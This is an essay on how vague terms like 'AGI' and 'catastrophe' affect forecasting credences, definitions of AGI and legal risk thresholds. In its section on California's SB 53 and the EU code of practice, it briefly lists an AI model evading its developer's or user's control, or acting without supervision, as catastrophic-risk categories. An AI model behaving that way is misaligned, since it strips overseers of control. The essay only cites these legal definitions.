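Stephen Schiffer distinguishes doubt about the facts, which he calls standard partial belief, from doubt about a borderline case, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the difference with coins. If two fair coins are about to be tossed, we should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Now suppose that one coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old, and that we half believe each description. It doesn't seem irrational to half believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. If we believed this only to degree 0.25, we would be treating the two descriptions like independent tosses.

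Schiffer's method gives the forecaster four numbers. Her standard partial belief, which comes from the clear outcomes, is 0.2 that AGI will arrive and 0.05 that it won't. Her vagueness-related partial belief, which comes from the borderline outcomes, is 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.345 that AGI will arrive and 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.405 that it won't. The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires. Smith adds the two in favour of AGI together, which gives the earlier figure of 0.545, but Schiffer keeps them separate.

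MacFarlane finds the idea compelling but thinks Schiffer hasn't given it consistent rules. For borderline claims, Schiffer gives an "and" statement the lower of its two halves' values. This rule leads to absurd results here, as it does for degrees of truth. For example, someone could half believe that a less capable system is AGI and a more capable one isn't.

The four numbers also don't add up to 1 when two claims are joined. MacFarlane takes two unrelated claims, that Frank is bald and that Mary is tall, and gives each a plausible set of four values that add up to 1. He then applies the principles in Schiffer's own examples to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and gets a total of 0.97. The forecaster's total would be further from 1. If she joined "AGI by 2030" to an unrelated claim with the same four values, she would get 0.04 and 0.0975 for standard belief and 0.345 and 0.405 for vagueness-related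 belief, a total of about 0.89.

Schiffer could look for better rules, and MacFarlane hopes somebody will. Field thinks it is unsatisfactory anyway to have two kinds of partial belief with separate laws, because neither is a special case of the other. He wants one kind of belief that follows the ordinary laws when a claim is precise and departs from them when it isn't.

### Field's missing 0.75

Field proposes that a person's degree of belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true. The forecaster should therefore believe to degree 0.2 that AGI will arrive by 2030 and to degree 0.05 that it won't. These add up to 0.25, and the missing 0.75 is the probability she gives to the question having no determinate answer. She can still be certain that AGI either will or won't have arrived by then, because that holds on every reading of "AGI". If she learns that the best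 system is on rung 700, her degrees of belief that it is AGI and that it isn't both fall to 0.

| Account | Credence for and against, now | If the best system is on rung 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicist | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Smith | 0.545 and 0.455 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Schiffer, standard belief | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0 and 0 |
| Schiffer, vagueness-related belief | 0.345 and 0.405 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
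| Field | 0.2 and 0.05 | 0 and 0 |

Field's credences in a vague claim and its negation distinguish two people who would get the same average. Someone who gives even odds to "a system will reach rung 800 by 2030" has credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1. Someone certain that a system will be borderline has credences of 0 and 0. The first person has a reason to look for more evidence, while Field thinks the second would be misguided to go on speculating.

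Field does not define "determinately". He compares it with "chance", which we also understand mainly through its effects on what we believe. Dietz, in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth*, objects that the comparison works only if we already understand the strange beliefs it relies on, and he doubts that we do. He also shows that the amount by which a person's credences in a claim and its negation fall short of 1 need not equal her credence that the claim is indeterminate. Suppose 0.1 of the forecaster's 0.75 shortfall belongs to outcomes where it is unclear whether the system is even borderline. Under Field's rules, she then believes only to degree 0.65 that the outcome will be borderline, although the shortfall is 0.75.

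### The argument from betting

The usual argument that credences must follow the laws of probability is based on bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credence in an event as the price she would set for a bet on it if a bookmaker could then choose either side. Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* illustrates this with a coin. If she prices a £10 bet on heads at £8, the bookmaker sells it to her and she pays too much. If she prices it at £2, he buys it from her and she receives too little. She can avoid both outcomes only by setting the price at £5.

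By the same method, a person's prices for $1 bets on a claim and on its denial must add up to $1. Dietz applies this to Field. If the forecaster sells a $1 bet on AGI for 20 cents and a $1 bet against it for 5 cents, she takes in 25 cents and pays out $1 whichever bet wins, a certain loss of 75 cents. Philosophers usually treat willingness to accept such a loss as a sign of irrational beliefs.

But this loss is certain only if one of the two bets has to win. Lawry, following the logician Jeff Paris, notes that any bet depends on a rule for which claims count as true. The forecaster can't set a price without a rule for borderline outcomes. Once she has that rule, she can work out the fair prices from her probabilities in the first table.

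| If the outcome is borderline | Fair price, $1 on AGI | Fair price, $1 against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bet pays | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Both bets pay | $0.95 | $0.80 | $1.75 |
| Everyone gets their stake back | $0.80 | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| A judge applies the middle reading | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Each bet pays in proportion to the weights | $0.545 | $0.455 | $1.00 |

Her opinion about AI is the same in every row. Field's numbers are the fair prices if neither bet pays in a borderline case, and Smith's are the fair prices if both bets pay in part. If the bookmaker returns the stakes in that case, only the clear outcomes matter, and the fair price is 0.2/0.25, or 80 cents. Market prices of 80 cents and 20 cents could therefore reflect the same forecast.

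Smith says that nobody should make an ordinary bet on a claim that may turn out borderline, because the bet could go undecided. He relies on bets with partial winnings instead. Keefe calls such bets unworkable in practice, since nobody could settle how true the claim was. Bettors could avoid this by writing the weights into the bet, but then they would be betting on the agreed weights rather than on the meaning of "AGI".

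Field could reply to Dietz that the betting argument doesn't apply where a question has no answer. Dietz thinks this would at most free us from the ordinary laws, without giving us a reason to adopt Field's. The first row does give Field's numbers a clear meaning, as reasonable prices for bets that pay only in clear cases. But that makes them ordinary probabilities of "clearly AGI" and "clearly not AGI", and it is hard to see why anyone should call them credences in "AGI" and "not AGI".

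### Reporting a range

Some philosophers think that a credence need not be a single number, even when the claim is precise. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn of 100 balls. Thirty are black, and the other seventy are red or blue in unknown proportions. A person's credence that a randomly drawn ball is black should be 0.3, but the evidence allows any credence from 0 to 0.7 that it is blue. On one view, her credence that it is blue should therefore be the whole range.

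The forecaster's range from 0.2 to 0.95 looks similar but comes from different readings of "AGI". More evidence about the urn would narrow the range for blue, whereas more evidence about AI may widen hers. If she learned that the best system will be on rung 700, her probability would be 1 on the loose reading and 0 on the other two, so her range would widen to 0 to 1. Choosing one reading would reduce the range to a single number. People who publish a range for AGI should explain whether it comes from thin evidence or from different definitions.

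Lyon adds that precise ranges also misrepresent most people's credences, because those credences have no exact endpoints, just as they have no exact single value. He compares credences to clouds, whose mass even a perfect instrument could not measure exactly because they have no exact edge. He reports evidence that combining people's single numbers with their ranges makes a group's estimates more accurate.

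Mahtani proposes instead that the word "credence" is itself vague. If she asked how confident you are that her neighbour has a tin of sardines, you might say 0.352, but you could as easily say 0.353. Mahtani compares this to a resting heart rate. No one's resting heart rate is exact to several decimal places, because it depends on how the person rests. A doctor can still use the figure, and it is certainly between 20 and 200 beats a minute. On this view, the forecaster can truthfully say that her credence in AGI by 2030 is above 0.1, even if no exact figure is correct.

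Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* argues against ranges with a pair of bets, offered to a forecaster one after the other. On the first she loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and on the second she wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. If she accepts only bets that are favorable at every probability in her range, she may turn down both, although together they guarantee her $5. For "AGI by 2030" that guarantee again depends on a rule for borderline outcomes, because she gets nothing if neither bet pays in such a case. Elga's argument is therefore strongest for precise claims, such as whether a system will reach rung 800.

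### Deciding without an answer

Two people can have the same credence on Smith's account and still have good reason to act differently. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, describes two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief who make different decisions. To see this on the ladder, suppose one official thinks there is a 0.545 chance that a laboratory has a system on rung 1,000 and a 0.455 chance that it has nothing. Another knows that the laboratory's system is in the middle of the ladder, where "it is AGI" is 0.545 true. The first should pay for an inspection because the result could change what she does, but the second would learn nothing from one.

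Andrew Bacon's *Vagueness and Thought* keeps ordinary probabilities for vague claims but limits their role. Bacon holds that rational people who agree on every precise matter will have the same credences about vague ones, and that it is irrational to care about a vague matter for its own sake. So if Bob and Cam differ, he would say that they disagree about some precise fact or that at least one of them is not fully rational. Many readers will find that too strict, but his point about caring is more persuasive. A minister planning for unemployment should use the four chances in the first table to ask how many people are likely to lose their jobs at each group of rungs. Knowing whether to call the outcome "AGI" would not then improve her plan.

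Sometimes a decision depends on the word, for instance because someone has made a promise. Williams argues in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014) that a rational person then has to resolve the borderline case arbitrarily, and that her choice binds her later decisions. Suppose a philanthropist has promised one gift to a university and another to a trade union when AGI arrives, and the best system reaches rung 700. She may treat it as AGI and pay both, or treat it as not AGI and wait. She may not pay the university and then tell the union that AGI hasn't arrived. Williams's rule allows more freedom than most promises should, because the person choosing may gain from the choice, but it does forbid the forecaster's habit of switching between readings.

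### Wording and survey answers

The forecaster's calculation assumes that she has a settled probability for each reading and is unsure only how to weight the readings. Surveys suggest that the probabilities people give also depend on how someone describes the event. One example is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the source of the dates 2047 and 2116 that Aguilera Briones cites. Researchers asked when machines would be able to do every task gave a combined forecast of even odds by 2047, while the combined forecast of those asked about every job gave even odds only by 2116.

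Vagueness does not explain the 69-year gap between the two dates. Neither question used the term "AGI", and both told people to consider what would be feasible and to ignore how quickly employers would adopt the machines. If jobs are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was later. Perhaps people who think about a surgeon or a lorry driver notice difficulties they overlook when they think about "every task", or perhaps they think a job involves more than its tasks. The results are consistent with either explanation. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the results don't show that any one of them was inconsistent.

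The effect on a forecast for 2030 is large. If we assume the same chance of arrival every year from 2023, even odds by 2047 imply a chance of about 18 per cent by the end of 2030, while even odds by 2116 imply about 5 per cent. Few people in 2026 would use the survey's dates, but later progress in AI doesn't remove the problem with its wording. A forecaster who replaces "AGI" with a careful definition still has to watch for this problem. She can describe the same threshold once as tasks and once as jobs, and estimate the chance of each before comparing them. If the two estimates differ by as much as the survey's did, she should work out why before she multiplies either by a weight.

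## Explication and the attempts to redefine AGI

Forecasters, regulators and companies could avoid much of the trouble with "AGI" by replacing the concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication and described a method for it. Because "AGI" could be replaced in many ways, people need such a method to tell good replacements from bad ones.

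### Carnap's method

Before replacing a concept, people should use examples to show which sense of the word they mean. Someone explicating "salt", for instance, should say whether she means the stuff on the kitchen table or the much larger class that chemists call salts. She can then propose a replacement, such as "sodium chloride", and judge it by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though Carnap allowed considerable differences.
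- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it allows people to state many general truths, such as laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

Carnap's best-known example is "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called *piscis*, covering only cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout life. *Piscis* differs from the old concept, but the animals it covers have far more in common, so zoologists can say more about them as a group.

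Carnap thought it made sense to ask whether an explication is satisfactory but not whether it is correct, because the old concept is too inexact to settle that. So people should ask whether a threshold of 800 tasks for AGI serves their purpose better than 500 or 950, not whether it is the true threshold.

Carnap also described how concepts develop from sorting to ranking to measuring. People first called things warm or not warm, then compared them as warmer or cooler, and finally measured temperature. The two best-known explications of AGI also go beyond sorting, one with ranked levels and the other with a percentage. Temperature became a useful number because it appears in laws, such as the one relating a gas's temperature to its volume. An AGI score should likewise have regular relationships with other things we can measure.

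Whether a replacement definition is good depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes for a definition of AGI: settling claims that it has arrived, giving people a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions early. False alarms are tolerable in a definition meant to trigger early precautions, but they would make one meant to settle a contract useless. Explications of "catastrophe" or "disempowerment" would have other purposes.

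### Does a replacement change the subject?

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. A physiology textbook, however exact, will not help a man who wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, if someone wonders whether machines can really think, telling them that a model scored 57 per cent answers a different question.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool. This is a good reply for people who have such a job. An official can set a threshold for which systems to inspect without knowing what thinking is. The threshold doesn't help a person who is asking about thinking, and he could fairly object if the official claimed it answered his question.

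Philosophers now call the wider practice of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". Sally Haslanger, for example, asked in 2000 what we want the concepts of gender and race to do for us. She proposed defining "woman" partly by social subordination, so that the concept would help people identify injustice. Critics objected that this definition excludes women who are not subordinated. Haslanger answered that such exclusions matter only if they defeat the definition's purpose.

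Herman Cappelen gave a more general reply to Strawson in *Fixing Language* (2018). He argued that what a word applies to can change while speakers go on discussing the same topic. If so, an explication of AGI can exclude some systems that people used to include and still be about AGI, so long as it doesn't change the meaning too much. Cappelen also doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean, and a laboratory that publishes a definition of AGI can't make the public adopt it.

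### Disputes about words

In 2011, David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about anything. Toby Walsh and Blaise Agüera y Arcas use "AGI" in different senses, and without the word they might accept each other's descriptions of what the models can and can't do. If they accept all such descriptions, their dispute is verbal.

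The test gives a different result for Dean Ball and Ajeya Cotra, who disagreed over whether Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Even if they stopped using "AGI", they would still have to ask whether the model could do most paid work without supervision, and they may well answer differently. The test can also be hard to finish, because people who give up "AGI" tend to use "general" or "intelligent" instead. These words cause the same trouble, so people may have to give them up too.

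David Plunkett and Tim Sundell explain why people may keep arguing after they learn that they use a word differently. In one of their examples, sports fans argue over whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The fans agree about the horse's races but disagree about how to use the word "athlete", because calling someone an athlete brings a kind of respect. Plunkett and Sundell call this "metalinguistic negotiation". It looks like a dispute about facts, but each side is using the word the way it thinks everyone should.

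Many disputes about AGI are negotiations over how to use the word. Whoever gets to apply it can influence investors, regulators and the public, so people have reasons to fight over it even when they agree about the machines. In other disputes, people have misunderstood each other. One can tell the two cases apart by pointing out that the parties use the word differently. People who misunderstood each other will be relieved, while those who are negotiating will explain why their use is better. The negotiators should then argue openly about the word's purposes, as Carnap's method requires.

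### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents the most widely discussed ranking and draws six principles from nine earlier definitions. Under these principles, whether a system counts as AGI should depend on what it can do, so consciousness is irrelevant. A definition should require both breadth and good performance. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. A system can qualify before anyone deploys it. Tests should use tasks that people value, and a definition should mark stages as well as an endpoint.

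The result is a grid with performance on one side and generality on the other. The example systems date from 2023 or earlier.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
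| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. To reach a general level, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they counted as Emerging overall.

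Morris and colleagues also place rival definitions on the grid, with Agüera y Arcas's sense of AGI at Emerging and the one in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. They treat autonomy separately, on a scale from using no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people might build a very capable system and choose not to let it act alone. This departs from the charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

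"Levels of AGI" leaves three questions open: which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks are compulsory. Its definition says "most" tasks, but it also says the required share will probably be "a very high percentage". On the 1,000-task ladder, "most" could mean 501 tasks and "a very high percentage" could mean 950, which is almost the whole gap between the loose and strict readings.

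In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also object that the grid has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality, narrow and general (summarised in the survey *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). A system that does 400 of the 1,000 tasks superbly has to go in one column or the other, though it fits neither well. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

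Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., March 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving a system and a large sample of people the same unseen tasks, then reporting what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. The paper plots only imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

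### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a score instead of levels. It defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make this testable, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The adapted version has ten domains worth ten points each, and a system is AGI when it scores all 100.

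| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
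| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among smaller skills. Reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and understanding other minds, and one each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 lost two of the induction points and the one for adaptation. The biggest gains between the two models were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, a deficit Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

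Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give sample questions but set no fixed exam. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for companies to train on the answers. In October 2025 the group thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a score for a later model. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent therefore doesn't measure the systems that people were calling AGI in September 2026.

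### Adding up unlike abilities

The total score doesn't show the zero for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues against equal weights because a system that retains nothing can't build on experience, as a slow thinker still can. He suggests basing the weights mainly on human data about how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence.

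His own example shows how difficult that is. His illustrative weights give reasoning 14 per cent and long-term storage 7 per cent, less than before. Applying them to the table raises GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64, although he began by complaining that a model without memory scored too well. He presents the weights as a starting point, but they show that using human data doesn't necessarily lower the score of a model without memory.

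Reynolds also objects to testing a model only once. If it scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow, the first figure measured something temporary. He would retest after a delay and without outside aids.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the equal weights and changes the way of averaging. The formula, for ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, is:

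M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula is the ordinary average, and strengths fully offset weaknesses. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5's from a previously published 58 per cent to 24.

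This penalises uneven systems, as intended, but it introduces new arbitrary choices. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory with one millionth and gets 16 per cent. One hundredth would have been just as defensible and would have given about 39 per cent. The range of p is another arbitrary choice.

The choice of weights and p doesn't affect whether a system is AGI under the definition, because a system with full marks in every domain scores 100 whatever they are. The choice matters for statements about how close a system is, such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI", and a percentage score encourages people to make such statements.

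### How the two explications do by Carnap's criteria

Both explications preserve much of the ordinary idea of AGI, since they require breadth and compare machines with people. But people are the clearest examples of general intelligence, and many would fail these tests. A typical lawyer can't read X-rays as well as the median radiologist, so if the grid's task list consisted of professional work, no human would reach the Competent level. The task ladder has the same defect. In the 2026 follow-up, a system passes an important mark when it beats the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do that. They are correlated, so more people would, but still fewer than half.

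The psychometric definition has a similar problem with "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, from calculus to keeping a musical beat, rather than someone with a degree. A historian who has forgotten her calculus would fall short, and a blind mathematician would lose most of the points for visual processing. It is better to treat a score of 100 as sufficient but not necessary for AGI. This standard could help a scientist avoid announcing AGI too early, but it would not give a regulator early warning.

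The score is more exact than the grid, which has no agreed tasks and no pass mark. But graders can disagree about whether a model has a skill, and the phrase "well-educated" adds little once the list of skills is fixed. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with people. The grid's labels are also inexact. It labels ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", which leaves readers to decide whether an emerging AGI is AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the grid put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. That matches the grid's rating for the few tasks they did well, but not their overall rating.

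The two approaches also disagree about software that keeps a model's notes, which accounted for the difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system relies on a huge working memory or a search tool to make up for poor long-term memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human participants the same tools. Both rules are clear enough to apply, but a company could choose the one that favours its product.

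Both definitions are weakest on fruitfulness. Nobody has shown that a system's level or score predicts anything the way temperature predicts the volume of a gas. Morris and colleagues suggest that mass job losses are likely around the Expert level, but no one can check this until there is a way to tell which systems are Expert. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation. Their scores for individual domains have been more useful than the total, because they revealed a specific weakness, the lack of lasting memory, that developers can work on.

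People remember the simplest part of each definition. "Levels of AGI" has a ladder of named levels, and "A Definition of AGI" has a score out of 100. Carnap ranked simplicity last among his requirements for an explication, and the score shows why, since it is the easiest part of the definition to quote but can mislead, as the paper itself warns.

### Giving up the word

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2026 that people stop using "AGI". She compares it to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away but covers a wide area once you are inside it. Machines have improved less evenly than a child does, so they could meet the different definitions of AGI years apart instead of at about the same time. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related proposal about the aims of research.

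Toner thinks people mainly use the word to say that a great change is coming or that AI still has a long way to go. For the first, she would name the milestone that is supposed to cause the change:

- AI research that runs without people, which could lead to very rapid progress
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause permanent mass unemployment
- self-sufficient AI, much like Cotra's milestone, which would no longer need people
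- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar list. It includes "Pandemic AI", which can design and produce a dangerous new pathogen, and "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

Terms like these are fruitful because each is tied to a decision. A health ministry deciding whether to restrict access to a model needs to know what it can do with viruses, and its scores for rhythm or reading speed are irrelevant. The terms are still vague. If an AI does all of a laboratory's research but a manager approves the budget, people could dispute whether the research runs without humans. The dispute would matter to the decision, though, and they could settle it by asking what the manager's approval prevents.

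But people used "AGI" for twenty years to refer roughly to machines much more general than the ones they had, and they still need a word for that. Toner suggests "superintelligence", which she admits is just as fuzzy but refers to something further away. It will presumably fail in the same way when systems get close. Contracts, charters and old forecasts also use "AGI", and someone will have to interpret them whatever term experts now prefer.

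Narrow milestones can also miss a change that is spread across all of them. Suppose an AI does 70 per cent of the work in research laboratories, 70 per cent of office work and most of the running of power plants. It has not reached any milestone that requires it to do all the work in one of these areas, but its combined effect could be enormous. A government that watched only the milestones would find no reason to act, whereas the term "AGI", despite its faults, would at least have prompted someone to look at the system as a whole.

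## Where catastrophe begins

Legislators and the organisers of a forecasting tournament have had to define "catastrophe" precisely, and their thresholds range from about 50 victims to about 800 million.

### Thresholds in law and forecasting

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It obliges the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", but leaves them to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

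- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

The original bill for New York's RAISE Act was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage (TechRepublic, *RAISE Act*). The amended text instead uses California's definition and numbers (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

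The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" and sets no numerical threshold for harm. *Article 3* ties the term to the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", and it must be able to spread widely. *Recital 110* adds examples, including harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to examine four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

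"Significant" is vague, and while the code was still a draft, a dispute began over how severe a risk must be. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that once a model is in the systemic-risk category, its risks need not be narrowed further by severity.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. With eight billion people alive, that is about 800 million deaths, or 16 million times California's threshold. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe.

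### What the numbers imply

A number makes a definition easier to apply, but choosing the number requires value judgements. If California's thresholds of 50 victims and $1 billion of damage are equally serious, each victim is valued at $20 million. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023. California's victim threshold also counts serious injuries the same as deaths, so 51 people each losing a hand would meet it just as 51 deaths would.

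The July 2025 draft put the threshold at 100 people, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Set against the bill's $1 billion threshold for damage, that implies $10 million a victim. By September legislators had lowered the threshold to 50 people, which doubled the implied figure and made the bill broader. The committee's September analysis lists the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents, and this one is not among them. The list does include an exception for falls in the value of shares, which New York also adopted. Under both laws, an AI-controlled cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of equipment is a catastrophe, but one that takes $50 billion off a company's market value without destroying anything is not.

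Legislators probably didn't intend an exchange rate between deaths and property damage. They may have picked two round numbers that each mark a serious event, without thinking them equally bad. The laws also don't apply the rate consistently. At $20 million a life, an attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property comes to $1.7 billion but meets neither threshold, while an attack that kills 51 people and damages no property comes to $1.02 billion and qualifies. But the two thresholds still trigger the same duties, so a developer has the same legal reason to plan for either kind of harm.

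The implied price of a life will also fall with inflation. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk". If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion will be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years, and the implied price will be about $15 million.

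The July draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law covers only a single incident, which is also a judgement about what counts as a catastrophe. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $20,000 from each of 100,000 people over a year, the $2 billion loss would clearly come from one scheme, but the developer's lawyers could now argue that there were 100,000 incidents, each far below the threshold. A thousand separate accidents that each killed one person would not qualify.

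In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses a train fire at Kaprun in Austria that killed 155 people, which the regional governor called a catastrophe. Few people would use the word for 155 deaths in road accidents over four months. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines a catastrophe as any outcome whose value falls below some threshold, so whether the road deaths qualify depends on whether they are one outcome or many. Stefánsson suggests that we might count them as one if they all resulted from a decision to raise the speed limit. By the same reasoning, a thousand deaths caused by one decision about a model's design could be one catastrophe.

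Other definitions treat deaths as worse when they happen together. Ralph Keeney called a risk more catastrophic than another with the same expected number of deaths if it could kill more people at once. By his definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson objects that this requires precise probabilities, which nobody has for the risks from AI. The judge Richard Posner defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. His definition fits the train fire but would exclude a slow disaster, however many people it killed. Whether concentrated deaths are worse than scattered ones is a moral question.

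The tournament's threshold excludes some events that most people would call catastrophes. Stefánsson cites estimates that the influenza pandemic after the First World War killed 50 to 100 million people. That was roughly 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, too few to meet the threshold. The five-year window also excludes some slower disasters. If a disaster killed 800 million people at an even rate over six years, only about 667 million would die in any five-year period.

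### Existential catastrophe

All these definitions except the EU's depend on deaths, injuries or money. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* notes that a lasting dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime, might begin with little bloodshed or economic damage. Philosophers have tried to cover such cases with the term "existential catastrophe".

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defining it as a risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Torres 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). Bostrom refined the concept in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential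 catastrophes* asks how much potential has to be lost, and whether the loss must come from a specific event. "Drastically" is vague, and "potential" depends on values, because people have to decide what the potential is for. Someone who thinks the best future is small and peaceful, for example, will not count it as a loss if humanity never settles other planets.

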